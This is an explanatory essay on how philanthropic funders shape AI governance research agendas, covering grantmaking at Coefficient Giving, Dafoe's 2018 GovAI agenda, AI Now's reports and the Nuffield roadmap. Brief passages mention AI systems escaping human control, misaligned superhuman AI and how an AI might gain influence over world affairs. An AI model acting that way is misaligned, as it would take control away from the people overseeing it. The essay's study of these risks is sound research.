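# Research Agendas in AI Governance at Philanthropically Funded Organisations

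## What AI governance research is and how donors pay for it

AI governance is the set of norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. The term also refers to the study of them. A researcher might ask whether governments should license the developers of the most powerful models, or how a hospital can tell whether a diagnostic system works on its own patients. Much of this research comes from institutes and think tanks that depend on donations from foundations and wealthy individuals. Each organisation has to decide which questions to study. A research agenda is a published statement of the questions that a group or a whole field should work on, sometimes in order of priority.

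The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2022) gave the term "AI governance" two meanings. Descriptively, it refers to policies, norms, laws and institutions. Normatively, it expresses the hope that these lead to good decisions, by which Dafoe meant effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive ones. Governance is broader than government, so it includes a company's internal rule about when to delay a release. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Muehlhauser distinguished research into what good governance would be from practice and influence, meaning efforts to get companies and governments to adopt the ideas. Many institutes do both.

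Technical AI safety is a neighbouring field with the same broad aim. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) wrote that safety researchers study how to build AI, while governance researchers study the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. For example, a method that makes a model refuse to help with a weapon is safety work, while a law that requires companies to test the method, and fines those that don't, is governance. Some technical work falls between the two fields. Engineers study how to protect a model's files from theft, or how a developer could disclose facts about a model without exposing private data, and their answers determine which rules a regulator could enforce.

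### From donor to researcher

Usually, a donor supplies the money, and a grantmaker either decides which projects receive it or advises the donor on that decision. The grant goes to a research organisation, whose researchers do the work.

One well-documented funding chain begins with Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who founded the foundation Good Ventures (GiveWell, 2017). Moskovitz also co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Their main adviser is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which now serves other donors as well. According to its *Our Structure*, most Coefficient Giving staff recommend grants but do not pay them. The money comes from Good Ventures, donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose holders suggest where the money goes) and several related bodies. Tuna chairs the board that governs the company employing the grant investigators, and Moskovitz sits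 on it, so both donors also have a role in grantmaking.

Investigators at Coefficient Giving typically find prospective grant recipients themselves. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the investigator talks to the candidate and often writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, an investigation of one to three months follows, which takes about 20 hours of the candidate's time. The investigator then argues the case to senior leaders. Their discussion occasionally leads to substantial changes, such as a narrower focus, which the investigator takes back to the candidate. The paying body then runs its own legal checks and formal approval, but these hardly ever change the outcome. Over 99.5% of the grants that leaders had conditionally approved went on to receive money. In practice, therefore, the investigators and the senior staff above them choose what to fund.

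Donors differ in how much they delegate. Under an older rule, Open Philanthropy asked that at least 90% of a programme officer's grantmaking be of a kind that Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. The rest could go ahead without meeting that test. *Custom grant portfolios*, by Coefficient Giving, describes a private donor who delegates much less, working with Coefficient Giving's staff on AI safety and selecting the grants one by one.

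Donors can also pay into a pooled fund and let its managers choose what to support, though the managers' knowledge limits what they will fund. EA Funds, which pools gifts from people who want to give as cost-effectively as possible, launched a Transformative AI Fund that for now will not pay for biosecurity or nuclear work unless it concerns AI. Its managers saw fewer opportunities in those subjects and had little expertise in them.

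Longview Philanthropy, another adviser, recommends a grant when at least two of its staff consider it exceptional. The donor then receives a written report with the best case against the grant and numerical predictions of its effects, according to Longview's *Grantmaking*. Longview has presented its service to wealthy donors partly as a way to support projects that the largest donors are unlikely to fund in full. But Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totalling about $3.3 million for Longview's running costs. Counting grantmakers can therefore overstate how many independent sources of money the field has.

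Individual researchers also have some freedom to choose what they study. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at the University of Oxford, runs three-month fellowships in which each participant carries out a supervised project of their choice, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). GovAI still decides whom to admit and which permanent teams to build.

Some funding chains are shorter. The Nuffield Foundation, an independent charitable trust, is donor, grantmaker and parent to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI. The foundation established the institute and, in its accounts, treats it as one of its three centres (Nuffield Foundation, 2024).

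### What the form of a grant decides

General support is a grant that the recipient may spend on its own priorities, so the research organisation's managers choose which questions to study. The funder influences the research when it picks the organisation and when it decides whether to renew the grant. Supervision between those decisions can be light. Coefficient Giving, for example, does not require formal written reports by default, though an investigator commonly asks for an update every six months.

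An institute with unrestricted money can choose its questions, but it has a reason to keep choosing similar ones. In its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, Coefficient Giving set a higher standard for general support than for single projects, and it expected an organisation's plans to stay close to its past successes. It advised institutes whose plans had moved away from their earlier work to apply for a project grant instead.

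A project grant pays for a specific piece of work, so the funder sees the research question before agreeing to pay and can reject it even if it thinks well of the applicant. Coefficient Giving looked for research proposals with a clear scope, which usually meant a list of questions to answer and some examples of related questions to leave out. It also suggested asking whether any of the most plausible findings would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. Researchers who expect this test will tend to drop questions of mainly theoretical interest before they write a proposal.

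With a request for proposals, a funder's public call for applications, the influence comes earlier still, because the funder names the subjects before anyone applies. Coefficient Giving named six:

- technical work that supports governance
- government policy
- the policies of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models
- international governance
- law
- strategic analysis, including studies of how a catastrophe might come about

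It would consider exceptional proposals on other subjects, but only if they bore on catastrophic risk.

The first criterion Coefficient Giving listed was the applicant's theory of change, an account of the steps by which an activity is supposed to lead to its intended result. A legal scholar might reason that a model statute will help legislative staff draft a bill, that the bill will require companies to report accidents, and that the reports will let regulators act before a larger accident. Any of these steps could fail, so the applicant has to make each one plausible. In the call, Coefficient Giving also specified the final result, which was a lower chance or severity of global catastrophe from transformative AI. Muehlhauser defines transformative AI as software that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. A study of errors in automated welfare decisions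 could therefore have an excellent theory of change and still not qualify, because it aims at a different result.

Calls differ in what they rule out. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), which shared a later Coefficient Giving call on AI and global health, warned academics that the funder was not looking for new AI tools aimed at specific health outcomes. The AI governance call closed in January 2026. Coefficient Giving moved staff time from that call to finding gaps in the field itself, so the investigators again take more of the initiative.

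### Where agendas appear

Few of the documents that set out research questions are called a "research agenda". Dafoe's 2018 document is one of them, and it is an open list. It sorts questions into three clusters: the technical landscape, the politics of AI, and the institutions that an ideal system of governance would have. Dafoe deliberately gave no strong advice on what to do first and argued that researchers should specialise according to their comparative advantage, interest and insight. The list still concentrates on extreme risks, in part because Dafoe wrote for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already gave such risks priority. An open list shows how its author divides up the subject, and for whom, but not which questions anyone will fund.

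A literature review, by contrast, sorts existing research. Matthijs Maas's *Advanced AI Governance* distinguishes work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies what various actors could do about it, and work that recommends particular policies. Maas found more organised literature on the problem than on concrete proposals, and included some topics without any sources to mark them as gaps. A review is therefore useful for finding neglected questions, but it misses unpublished work, and this field has a lot of it. Maas estimated that the review captured at best about 70% of the research on many of its questions.

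A funder's call is more direct evidence of what the funder wants, because it offers money for work on each subject listed. The evidence is still partial, since Coefficient Giving finds most of its recipients without a call, and a list of eligible subjects does not show which applications succeeded. Some grantmaking has no such public agenda. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* page describes a private fund whose managers offer their first report on its grants to prospective donors giving more than $100,000.

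Research organisations also publish plans, usually for a year but sometimes for longer. For 2026, GovAI intended to keep investing in risk management, threat modelling, US policy and the economic effects of AI. It hoped to add other subjects, including the military use of AI and the automation of AI research. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Strategy 2025-28* (2025) covers three years and has four objectives, including finding out what "AI in the public interest" could mean and examining ways of redistributing power. A plan is good evidence of what managers intend to staff, but weaker evidence of what will happen. GovAI cautioned that its researchers' priorities might shift substantially during the year. Plans also usually omit the subjects that managers considered and rejected.

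Annual reports describe completed work and often explain where its questions came from. LawAI's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, attributes the year's priorities to fast-moving policy debates and a need for independent legal analysis. LawAI staff briefed congressional aides on a proposed federal moratorium and advised the European AI Office on a code of practice for AI models, so legislators' timetables helped to set the agenda. For 2026, LawAI announced an emphasis on "radical optionality", meaning policies that keep choices open while the course of AI is uncertain. Because donors read them, annual reports tend to dwell on finished and successful work. GovAI names its main funders but lists them apart from its research teams, so readers cannot tell which donor funded which question. Comparing one year's plan with the next year's report is a better check than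 reading either document alone.

### Two groups of funders and researchers

One group puts catastrophic risk first. Its members think AI may become powerful enough to kill very many people or permanently damage civilisation, for example by helping someone design a pathogen or by escaping human control. They believe harm on this scale justifies preparation even if its probability is uncertain. Writing for Coefficient Giving in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen say its staff have always thought good outcomes the most likely. They argue that philanthropy should still fund work on the worst cases because companies have relatively weak commercial incentives to invest in safety. GovAI focuses mainly on security threats, but also supports research on unemployment, inequality and privacy because it believes many of the solutions overlap.

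Another group puts present harms first, such as biased facial recognition systems that misidentify people and automated decisions that are not explained to the people they affect. Its members want evidence that a system works for everyone in the school or hospital that uses it. They also want the people affected to have a say, and they see the concentration of power in a few technology companies as a cause of many separate harms. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* describes a pooled fund with 17 funding partners. More than half of the organisations in its cohort work on social and environmental justice, which the fund connects to the need for those most affected by AI to shape its future. Such work can also look ahead, as in the Ada Lovelace Institute's plans to study advanced AI assistants and disruption to the labour market.

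The two communities do differ, but the division between them is rough. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff point out that people in both may worry about privacy, manipulation, lost jobs and the need for independent audits, and they warn that broad descriptions of the communities mischaracterise many of their members.

### Company, government and university money

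Companies and governments fund this research alongside philanthropic donors. AI developers can give their policy staff access to models and internal information that outsiders lack, but they have a commercial interest in the answers. Governments can act on the research they fund, though researchers who depend on them may find it harder to criticise their policies. Some institutions combine funding sources to protect themselves from such pressures. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Our funding* page describes joint support from two charities and the Medical Research Council, a British public funder, on a rolling five-year basis meant to preserve intellectual independence.

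Universities have their own aims. The *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) of ai@cam, Cambridge's AI programme, describes connecting researchers with public services, policymaking and the creation of new businesses. Universities also receive philanthropic grants, but more slowly than other non-profits do. In 2024, Coefficient Giving's median time from formal approval to payment was 50 days for American universities and 22 days for other American non-profits.

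On its *Our funders* page, the Ada Lovelace Institute credits its partners and funders with supporting its independence from government, academic institutions and the private sector. Such support does not make an organisation independent of its donors. Campos and Schiff observe that large and sustained giving allowed Open Philanthropy to express its strategic preferences and ideology through many channels.

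## The first lists of research questions, 2014 to 2018

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave early researchers on AI governance much of their subject matter. Bostrom considered what might happen if someone built a machine far more capable than people at nearly everything, including how quickly it could improve itself and whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. Towards the end he discussed strategy, such as the order in which powerful technologies should arrive and whether anyone should promote research on copying human brains into software. The chapters don't end with lists of open questions, so other people drew them up. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, which began in 2005 as part of a school that the technology writer James Martin had endowed.

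### From superintelligence to public policy

Luke Muehlhauser had started collecting questions before the book came out, while heading what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to make highly capable AI safe. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a 2012 series of posts, Muehlhauser listed questions about strategy in no particular order and asked readers which three to five looked easiest to make progress on. Another list, on "superintelligence strategy", followed in 2014. MIRI relied on donations, and Muehlhauser reported that its appeal that summer had raised more than $400,000 with the help of over 100 donors.

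MIRI also ran an online group, announced in *Superintelligence reading group*, to discuss Bostrom's book. One of the weekly posts, *Superintelligence 8*, contains four research topics taken almost entirely from Muehlhauser's list. They include how to measure the intelligence of a machine that doesn't think like a person, how, concretely, an AI could gain influence over world affairs, and how much of the universe's matter and energy humanity could use. Only the topic about influence comes close to governance. In *Project guide*, Grace and Muehlhauser suggested that a researcher with a broad knowledge of computer science compile a list of mechanisms by which an AI that outperformed people in every cognitive job might gain influence. They warned that few journals would publish the result, and admitted that they had no strong reasons to think their methods were the best.

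Such a list would have helped to settle a disagreement with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had objected that Bostrom simply assumed a large gain in intelligence would bring an equally large gain in power. If nobody could describe a plausible route from one to the other, Davis's objection would stand. Readers discussing the post went on to argue about treaties. One wanted talks like those on nuclear weapons and land mines. Another replied that governments would sign a ban and then break it in secret, because a few researchers and some computers are easy to hide. A third thought policy responses deserved much more thought than they were getting.

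AI Impacts, a research group that Grace led, held a workshop in January 2015 on "multipolar" futures, in which no single AI system or owner dominates. Its *List of multipolar research projects* contains questions closer to political science. One is whether one vote per person is still workable if anyone with money can create new agents cheaply. AI Impacts marked the more concrete projects but did not otherwise order the list by priority, and it referred readers who wanted more to Muehlhauser's list.

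Economists and lawyers had a larger place in the priorities that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, promoted in 2015. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) asked which jobs machines would take over and in what order, and whether the resulting inequality would be greatest along lines of race, class and gender. They asked who should be liable when a self-driving car kills someone, even if such cars save lives overall, and whether autonomous weapons could be defined precisely enough to ban them. They also proposed criteria for comparing policies, such as whether a regulator could verify compliance and whether the policy would stifle useful technology. Attendees at a conference that year commented on the draft, and nearly 7,000 people signed an open letter in support.

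Russell and colleagues put all their questions about jobs, law and policy in the short-term half of the article. The long-term half, on a time when machines might surpass people at most cognitive tasks, covers questions in computer science: how to prove that a system meets its specification, how to write the right specification, how to keep the system secure and how to keep it under human control. It had little to offer a political scientist who wanted to know how governments should prepare for such machines.

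The institute could fund work on these priorities because Elon Musk had given it $10 million in January 2015 for a grant programme. Its longer *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* invites "potential grantees" to suggest topics it had missed. The chapter on policy and collaboration takes up one page of 27, though the pages on forecasting contain more questions about governments, such as under what conditions a state would ban or nationalise advanced AI projects, and what happens when one country restricts a technology and another invests heavily in it. Bostrom received one of the grants, for a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center. The Future of Life Institute described the centre's aim as understanding, and ultimately shaping, the strategic landscape of long-term AI development.

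### GovAI and the problem it set out to study

Dafoe, who had taught at Yale, built a research group at Bostrom's institute in Oxford to work on such questions. The group was first called the Governance of AI Program and later the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Both names appear in the agenda that Dafoe drafted in July 2017 and published as version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. GovAI left the university in 2021 and became an independent non-profit.

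Dafoe's agenda does not name a funder, but in 2017 Open Philanthropy made a grant to Yale for his research on the global politics of AI. The European Research Council, a public body, and the Future of Life Institute also funded related work by Dafoe, Bostrom and their colleague Carrick Flynn on policy towards superintelligent AI.

Dafoe introduced the problem with a scenario in which a leading laboratory concludes that, with a big push, it could develop superhuman abilities in fields such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy within 6 to 24 months. Nobody in the scenario knows which abilities will come first, how hard it will be to make them safe, or what the laboratory and its government should do. The agenda describes AI governance as preparing for that situation and for other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI. To show that the work was urgent, Dafoe cited a survey in which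 the median AI expert gave about a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at all tasks within a decade, and about 25% within two. Dafoe added that such forecasts were not especially reliable, since nobody had checked how well the experts judged probabilities.

The agenda names four sources of catastrophic risk:

- Lasting totalitarianism. Lie detectors, constant surveillance and autonomous weapons could let a ruler hold power without the cooperation of soldiers or the public.
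- War between great powers, including nuclear war. A state might attack before a rival's AI gave it an overwhelming advantage, or a crisis might escalate faster than people could manage.
- Superhuman AI systems whose goals don't fully match human values, which could lead to human extinction. Dafoe thought this much more likely if companies or countries were racing one another, because safety work takes time and money.
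- The gradual loss of what people value through competition. Each company or state gives up a little of what it cares about to keep pace with its rivals, until little is left.

Dafoe defined transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, which covers more than these catastrophes. Open Philanthropy's definition, which Dafoe quoted from a 2016 text by Holden Karnofsky, required a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Dafoe chose an intermediate definition, partly because a broader term would connect researchers with the many people who study less extreme effects of AI, though it might also draw attention away from the most important ones. Dafoe also argued that large changes can look small when they begin, as the first steam engines did. Funders can miss them too. Dafoe recalled in a footnote that the Rockefeller Foundation, a major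 funder, took about ten years after the discovery of penicillin to recognise that it was worth serious investment.

### The three clusters

Dafoe compared the field to planning a new city. Someone has to know the price and strength of steel, someone has to understand what developers, residents and businesses want and how they might obstruct one another, and someone has to draw a plan they could all accept. The agenda's three research clusters correspond to these jobs.

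The technical landscape cluster covers what AI can do and will be able to do. Its questions include how much a system improves with more computing power, data or training time, whether outsiders could tell if a system is safe without learning its developer's secrets, and whether progress will come gradually or in a jump across many abilities at once.

A footnote contains a small model of how a jump could happen. Suppose that progress depends on three inputs and equals the smallest of them:

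f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z)

Suppose AI developers have the computing power and data they need but lack a necessary algorithm. They make no progress until someone finds the algorithm, and then progress jumps immediately. An observer who had tracked only results would have had no warning. This is why Dafoe wanted researchers to measure algorithms, computing power and data separately, and to find out which countries and companies held them.

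This cluster also includes the cost of safety. Dafoe sorted opinions by how much a developer would need to spend to prevent a catastrophe. The amount is 1% to 10% of the cost of developing the system in the easy case, 10% to 100% in the medium case, and more than 100% in the hard case. For a system that costs $100 million, the easy case means at most $10 million, which a company might pay out of ordinary caution. In the hard case, a company that paid would fall far behind one that didn't, and governments might need much stronger measures.

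The research questions on AI politics are about how companies, states and the public will compete and cooperate. One is whether surveillance and automated persuasion will make authoritarian governments more durable. Another is whether countries could agree on a global tax system if profitable companies can move abroad to avoid paying to support displaced workers. A third is whether a race to develop AI is more dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead.

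If a narrow lead is more dangerous than a wide one, helping the leader stay ahead, perhaps by keeping its research secret, could make everyone safer. Dafoe thought it would arguably be better in that case for the leaders to stop their capabilities from spreading. But the agenda also cites an economic model in which competitors race hardest when they are far apart. Protecting the leader also concentrates power, which makes the first of the four risks worse.

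Besides listing questions about how to avoid a race, Dafoe proposed six conditions that make international agreements more likely. Four looked unfavourable for AI: states had no shared idea of what an agreement should contain, they would struggle to verify compliance, they could lose a great deal if a rival cheated, and they had strong incentives to cheat themselves. The other two, a shared perception of danger and a trusting relationship, could be more favourable. Writing in the first year of the US-China trade war, Dafoe described relations between China and the West as fairly cooperative for rivals in an arms race. Dafoe outlined four kinds of international body, ranging from one that only sets safety standards to one that controls the most dangerous AI development, and considered only the standards body almost certainly feasible.

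Ideal governance is about what everyone would build if they could cooperate. Its questions included which values different cultures, companies and governments could agree on, which institutions would prevent new extreme risks while infringing people's freedom as little as possible, and whether societies could commit now to sharing future wealth, while nobody knows who will own it. Dafoe acknowledged that preventing extreme risks of this kind might require central control over AI development or extensive surveillance of AI projects, and identified a conflict between security and autonomy. This was the least developed cluster, both in the agenda and among the people working on AI governance.

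Slides from a talk by Dafoe, on the website of the Future of Life Institute (2019), add a fourth cluster called policy, which covers translating long-term goals into concrete near-term action. The 2018 agenda has no such section and contains little on how answers to its questions would reach officials or companies, a subject Dafoe took up in 2020. Matthijs Maas, whom Dafoe had thanked in 2018, later put technical questions first, as the agenda had, in the problem-mapping part of *Advanced AI Governance*.

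Dafoe's agenda discussed harms from systems already in use mainly for what they reveal about more advanced AI. When Google's photo service labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, the company responded by removing the category. Dafoe cited this as a local patch that would not work for AI in general, but did not ask who suffers from such errors or what the company owes them. He gave inequality more space, partly because it could change which governments survive and what kinds of global institutions are possible. He considered near-term security problems worth studying because many resemble milder versions of later ones. Russell and colleagues, by contrast, had treated unequal effects by race, class and gender as a research subject in its own right.

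### How to choose a question

Dafoe recommended that researchers judge a question by its importance, tractability and neglectedness, and also ask whether it interests them and whether they are better placed than others to answer it. Open Philanthropy used the first three criteria to choose its causes, so researchers who followed this advice would reason much as the funder did.

Dafoe wrote that a question is more likely to be important if the answer would affect an urgent policy decision or reveal a consideration that changes how the whole problem is understood. He considered a question more likely to be tractable if the researcher has a well-defined method, can study it in isolation, or can reduce it to facts. He considered it more likely to be neglected if the answer doesn't "directly and exclusively" add to someone's profit or power, and if established academic fields ignore it.

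Two questions from the agenda illustrate the rule: how AI performance rises with computing power and data (labelled "scaling" in the table), and which institutions would prevent extreme risks with the least infringement of freedom.

 The scores, from 1 to 5, are invented for illustration.

| Criterion | Scaling | Institutions that infringe least |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 4: forecasts of AI progress depend on it | 5: a bad answer could mean catastrophe or tyranny |
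| Tractability | 4: experiments and company data can answer much of it | 1: no experiment can settle how to weigh freedom against security |
| Neglectedness | 2: AI companies already study it for their own purposes | 5: it belongs to the least developed cluster |
| Sum | 10 | 11 |
| Product | 32 | 25 |

Dafoe gave no weights or formula for combining the scores. A researcher who adds them would choose institutions, while one who multiplies them would choose scaling, because a very low score on any criterion lowers a product more than a sum.

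The individual scores are open to dispute as well. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI had just published an estimate that the computing power behind leading AI systems was doubling every 3.5 months. Companies clearly profit from such knowledge, but governments can use it too, so it doesn't add "exclusively" to anyone's profit. Readers could also disagree about whether scaling was neglected as a public question or whether OpenAI was already studying it enough.

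The importance of a research question depends on forecasts of AI progress. Dafoe considered most questions about domestic politics less relevant if AI with general reasoning ability was less than ten years away. If many abilities arrived at once, much of the proposed work on the order in which they were likely to arrive would be wasted. Two researchers could therefore apply the rule carefully and disagree only because they expected different rates of progress.

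Researchers might then choose questions by comparative advantage. An engineer with access to training records would probably choose scaling, and a constitutional lawyer would choose institutions. Dafoe's simplest advice was to begin with whichever questions "most grab you". That suits a new field that needs many kinds of people, but the field's actual priorities will then depend heavily on who joins and who can get paid.

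### The preface and its intended readers

In the agenda's preface, Dafoe gave several reasons for concentrating on risks more than opportunities: risks often need earlier attention, markets are less likely to deal with them, and many people feel losses more strongly than gains. He chose extreme risks over moderate ones because of the audience, which included philanthropists as well as scholars and policymakers. He had in mind many people at GovAI's collaborating institutions and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited time and money.

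This is unusually direct evidence that potential donors' interests helped to set the scope of a research agenda, but it doesn't prove that Dafoe would otherwise have written about something else. Dafoe gives an independent argument for the focus in the introduction, which is that extreme risks spill across borders and generations, so the people responsible for them have too little reason to prevent them. Dafoe also cautioned that the focus did not necessarily mean that extreme dangers were probable, or even the most important.

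Dafoe also did not rank the questions in the document, despite being willing to tell individuals what to prioritise. Some of the ranking may therefore have happened in conversations that left no public record. An outsider could learn from the document which questions Dafoe thought worth asking, but not which projects Dafoe would have recommended to a particular student or donor.

In the preface, Dafoe also warned that the agenda was neither concise nor close to comprehensive, and that some topics might have received too little detail because they lay outside Dafoe's expertise. Experts could write short reviews of neglected topics, and anyone could email comments for later versions. By 2022 Dafoe was arguing that the whole field should have an expansive and ambitious scope.

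### The people thanked

Dafoe wrote most of the text and thanked 39 people for comments, conversations and related work, 13 of them especially. Two of the 13 were at Open Philanthropy in August 2018. Karnofsky ran it, and Muehlhauser had joined its research staff after leaving MIRI. Two more worked at AI companies. Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was at OpenAI, and Jan Leike was a researcher at DeepMind. The 39 also included Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds research on AI risk.

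The acknowledgements are good evidence that Dafoe knew the thinking of people at a major funder and two leading companies before publishing, but they show little about what those people wanted or whether they got it. Dafoe also thanked people for "related work", so Karnofsky might have proposed a whole section, corrected one sentence, or only written something that Dafoe found useful. The people thanked did not necessarily agree with the result, and readers can't tell from the acknowledgements which suggestions Dafoe turned down.

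In a footnote to the four catastrophic risks, Dafoe thanked Daniel Dewey, then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, for suggesting "this clear statement of the risks". Someone at the funder therefore supplied at least some of the wording of a central passage. Dafoe also quoted Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, but adopted a broader one. These passages suggest that Dafoe took ideas from the funder's staff selectively.

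Despite contact with companies, Dafoe included subjects that were awkward for them. He asked how a state could take control of AI companies, suggested that whistleblowers might need incentives and protection, and expected the public to demand a share of the wealth of AI monopolies. Without earlier drafts, nobody can tell whether other awkward questions were dropped.

The acknowledgements also show how small the field was. Eight of the people Dafoe thanked in 2018 had also been thanked in the Future of Life Institute's survey, including Bostrom, Grace, Tallinn, Dewey and Muehlhauser. Several had changed roles in between. Before joining Open Philanthropy, Dewey had co-written the 2015 priorities and Muehlhauser had compiled the 2014 list. Open Philanthropy had hired people who had already spent years deciding which questions mattered, so its views on research came partly from the community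 it went on to fund.

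## Research on present harms and the public interest, from 2016

In July 2016, two years before Dafoe published an agenda centred on extreme risks, 100 experts spent a day discussing what AI would soon mean for inequality, labour, health care and ethics. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google chaired the event, which the Obama White House helped to organise as part of a series of workshops on AI. According to the AI Now Institute's *2016 Symposium*, the experts received primers on the four subjects before their private workshop. Only the evening programme was open to the public.

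Crawford and Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University. In the announcement of the *AI Now 2017 Report*, Crawford said they did so because society's most sensitive institutions were adopting AI, people were already feeling the effects, and those effects urgently needed more research. Researchers with this concern look for a court, hospital or employer that already uses an AI system and study how the system has affected people.

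### AI Now's ten recommendations

*AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017), the institute's second annual report, drew on another symposium and workshop and on recent academic literature. It covered four subjects: labour and automation, bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, and ethics and governance. Health care no longer had its own heading. Rights and liberties was a new heading, and the authors connected it to a recent rise in political authoritarianism. AI Now could respond to events quickly because it revised its subjects after a year, but it might also drop a subject before anyone had answered the questions about it.

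In their pages on labour, Campolo and colleagues recommended research on how software used to manage workers changed the balance of power between workers and owners, which few researchers had studied. Employers were already using such software to hire, monitor and dismiss people, who often didn't know how it judged them. Popular media concentrated on whether machines would take people's jobs. Campolo and colleagues agreed that this deserved study too, and cited an estimate that machines could take over about a third of workplace tasks for most workers.

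Most of the ten recommendations tell a particular group what to do:

- Public agencies in criminal justice, health care, welfare and education should stop using "black box" systems, which nobody outside can examine. At a minimum, the public should be able to audit and test them.
- Companies should test a system for bias and errors before releasing it, publish the methods and results, and keep monitoring it afterwards.
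- Universities, conferences and companies should publish data on the participation of women and minorities in AI research.
- People from many disciplines should help to write standards for auditing systems in everyday use.

Campolo and colleagues wanted companies to prioritise the experiences of marginalised communities when monitoring high-stakes systems, but none of the ten recommendations gives those communities a task of their own. The AI Now Institute's view of these communities had changed a year later, when its *AI Now 2018 Report* (2018) included sections on strategic lawsuits and on an emerging coalition between researchers and campaign organisers.

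### Lawsuits as a source of questions

AI Now had already begun working with lawyers. In June 2018 it held a workshop with a New York University law centre and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The MacArthur Foundation supported the event, according to the AI Now Institute's *Current Strategies for Litigating Government Use of Algorithmic Decision-Making*. The resulting report, *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), is organised by the areas in which people had challenged government systems: Medicaid and other benefits, evaluations of public school teachers, predictions of criminal risk, and DNA analysis in criminal cases. One workshop session covered the role of technical experts and social scientists.

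Richardson, Schultz and Southerland (2019), in *Litigating Algorithms 2019 U.S. Report*, valued litigation for holding agencies and their suppliers accountable and for revealing the concrete effects of faulty systems. Courts can order disclosures that researchers can only request, such as how an agency calculates a disabled person's hours of home care. In MuckRock's *In case after case, courts reshape the rules around AI*, Rashida Richardson, AI Now's director of policy research, explained that some of the institute's research was for legal and policy advocates, and that the institute looked for gaps in what they had.

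Research questions drawn from lawsuits leave out some harms, though. A lawsuit requires someone who can show a loss, a law that might forbid what caused it, and a lawyer willing to take the case. A hiring system that slightly lowers the chances of a million applicants may never be challenged in court, because no applicant can tell that the system was the reason they were rejected.

In 2017 both founders of the AI Now Institute still held posts at large technology companies. The institute now reports that its money comes from foundations, generally without ties to specific projects, and that it doesn't let funders dictate its research areas. In June 2024 InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks advocacy groups, listed the institute's supporters as the Open Society Foundations, the Ford Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation, Omidyar Network and Luminate. The last two are both funded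 from the fortune of Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay.

### A $27 million fund

Omidyar Network had also helped to create a much larger source of money for this kind of research, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) announced the fund on 10 January, and it began with $27 million. The other donors were the Knight Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the investor Jim Pallotta. According to Harvard Law School, the fund was meant to stimulate research around the world on making AI serve the public, and it prioritised applied work and teaching.

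Later that year the fund committed its first $7.6 million to nine organisations. It concentrated on the media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M*. In all three areas, researchers could study products that people were already using or testing.

The Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million* described the grants as a way to amplify the voice of civil society. But $5.9 million of the $7.6 million went to the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. The other seven organisations shared $1.7 million, about $240,000 each on average. Two wealthy universities therefore had far more capacity to choose research questions than the smaller groups did.

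### How Nuffield commissioned a roadmap

In Britain, the Nuffield Foundation commissioned a research agenda to inform the work of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which it was then setting up. Five researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, wrote the agenda, *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019), and called it a roadmap. In the foreword, Nuffield's chief executive, Tim Gardam, wrote that the foundation wanted to fund more research in this area and hoped the roadmap would help to generate relevant proposals.

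The authors began with over 100 academic papers in English, from fields including computer science, law and philosophy, and added policy documents from several continents and widely cited news articles. They then held three workshops, each with at least 20 experts, and some discussions with groups of five to ten people. Gardam was one of thirteen reviewers, but outsiders cannot tell whether Gardam's comments changed anything. Nuffield stated that the views were the authors' own and not necessarily the foundation's.

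Whittlestone and colleagues looked for gaps by comparing other groups' lists of issues and principles. The AI company DeepMind, for example, grouped accountability with governance, while the Partnership on AI, whose members include large technology companies, grouped it with fairness and transparency. Neither list had an obvious place for AI Now's "rights and liberties". Few of these groups explained their categories, so the researchers could not tell whose priorities the lists served or be confident that they covered everything important.

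The comparison led to three criticisms of existing work. Writers used important words without agreeing on their meaning. They endorsed several values but paid too little attention to conflicts between them. They also lacked evidence about what the technology could do, how it was affecting people and what different groups wanted. The roadmap has a similar weakness on this last point, because its authors recommended consulting the public but built their own agenda mainly from literature and talks with experts.

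### Three meanings of fairness

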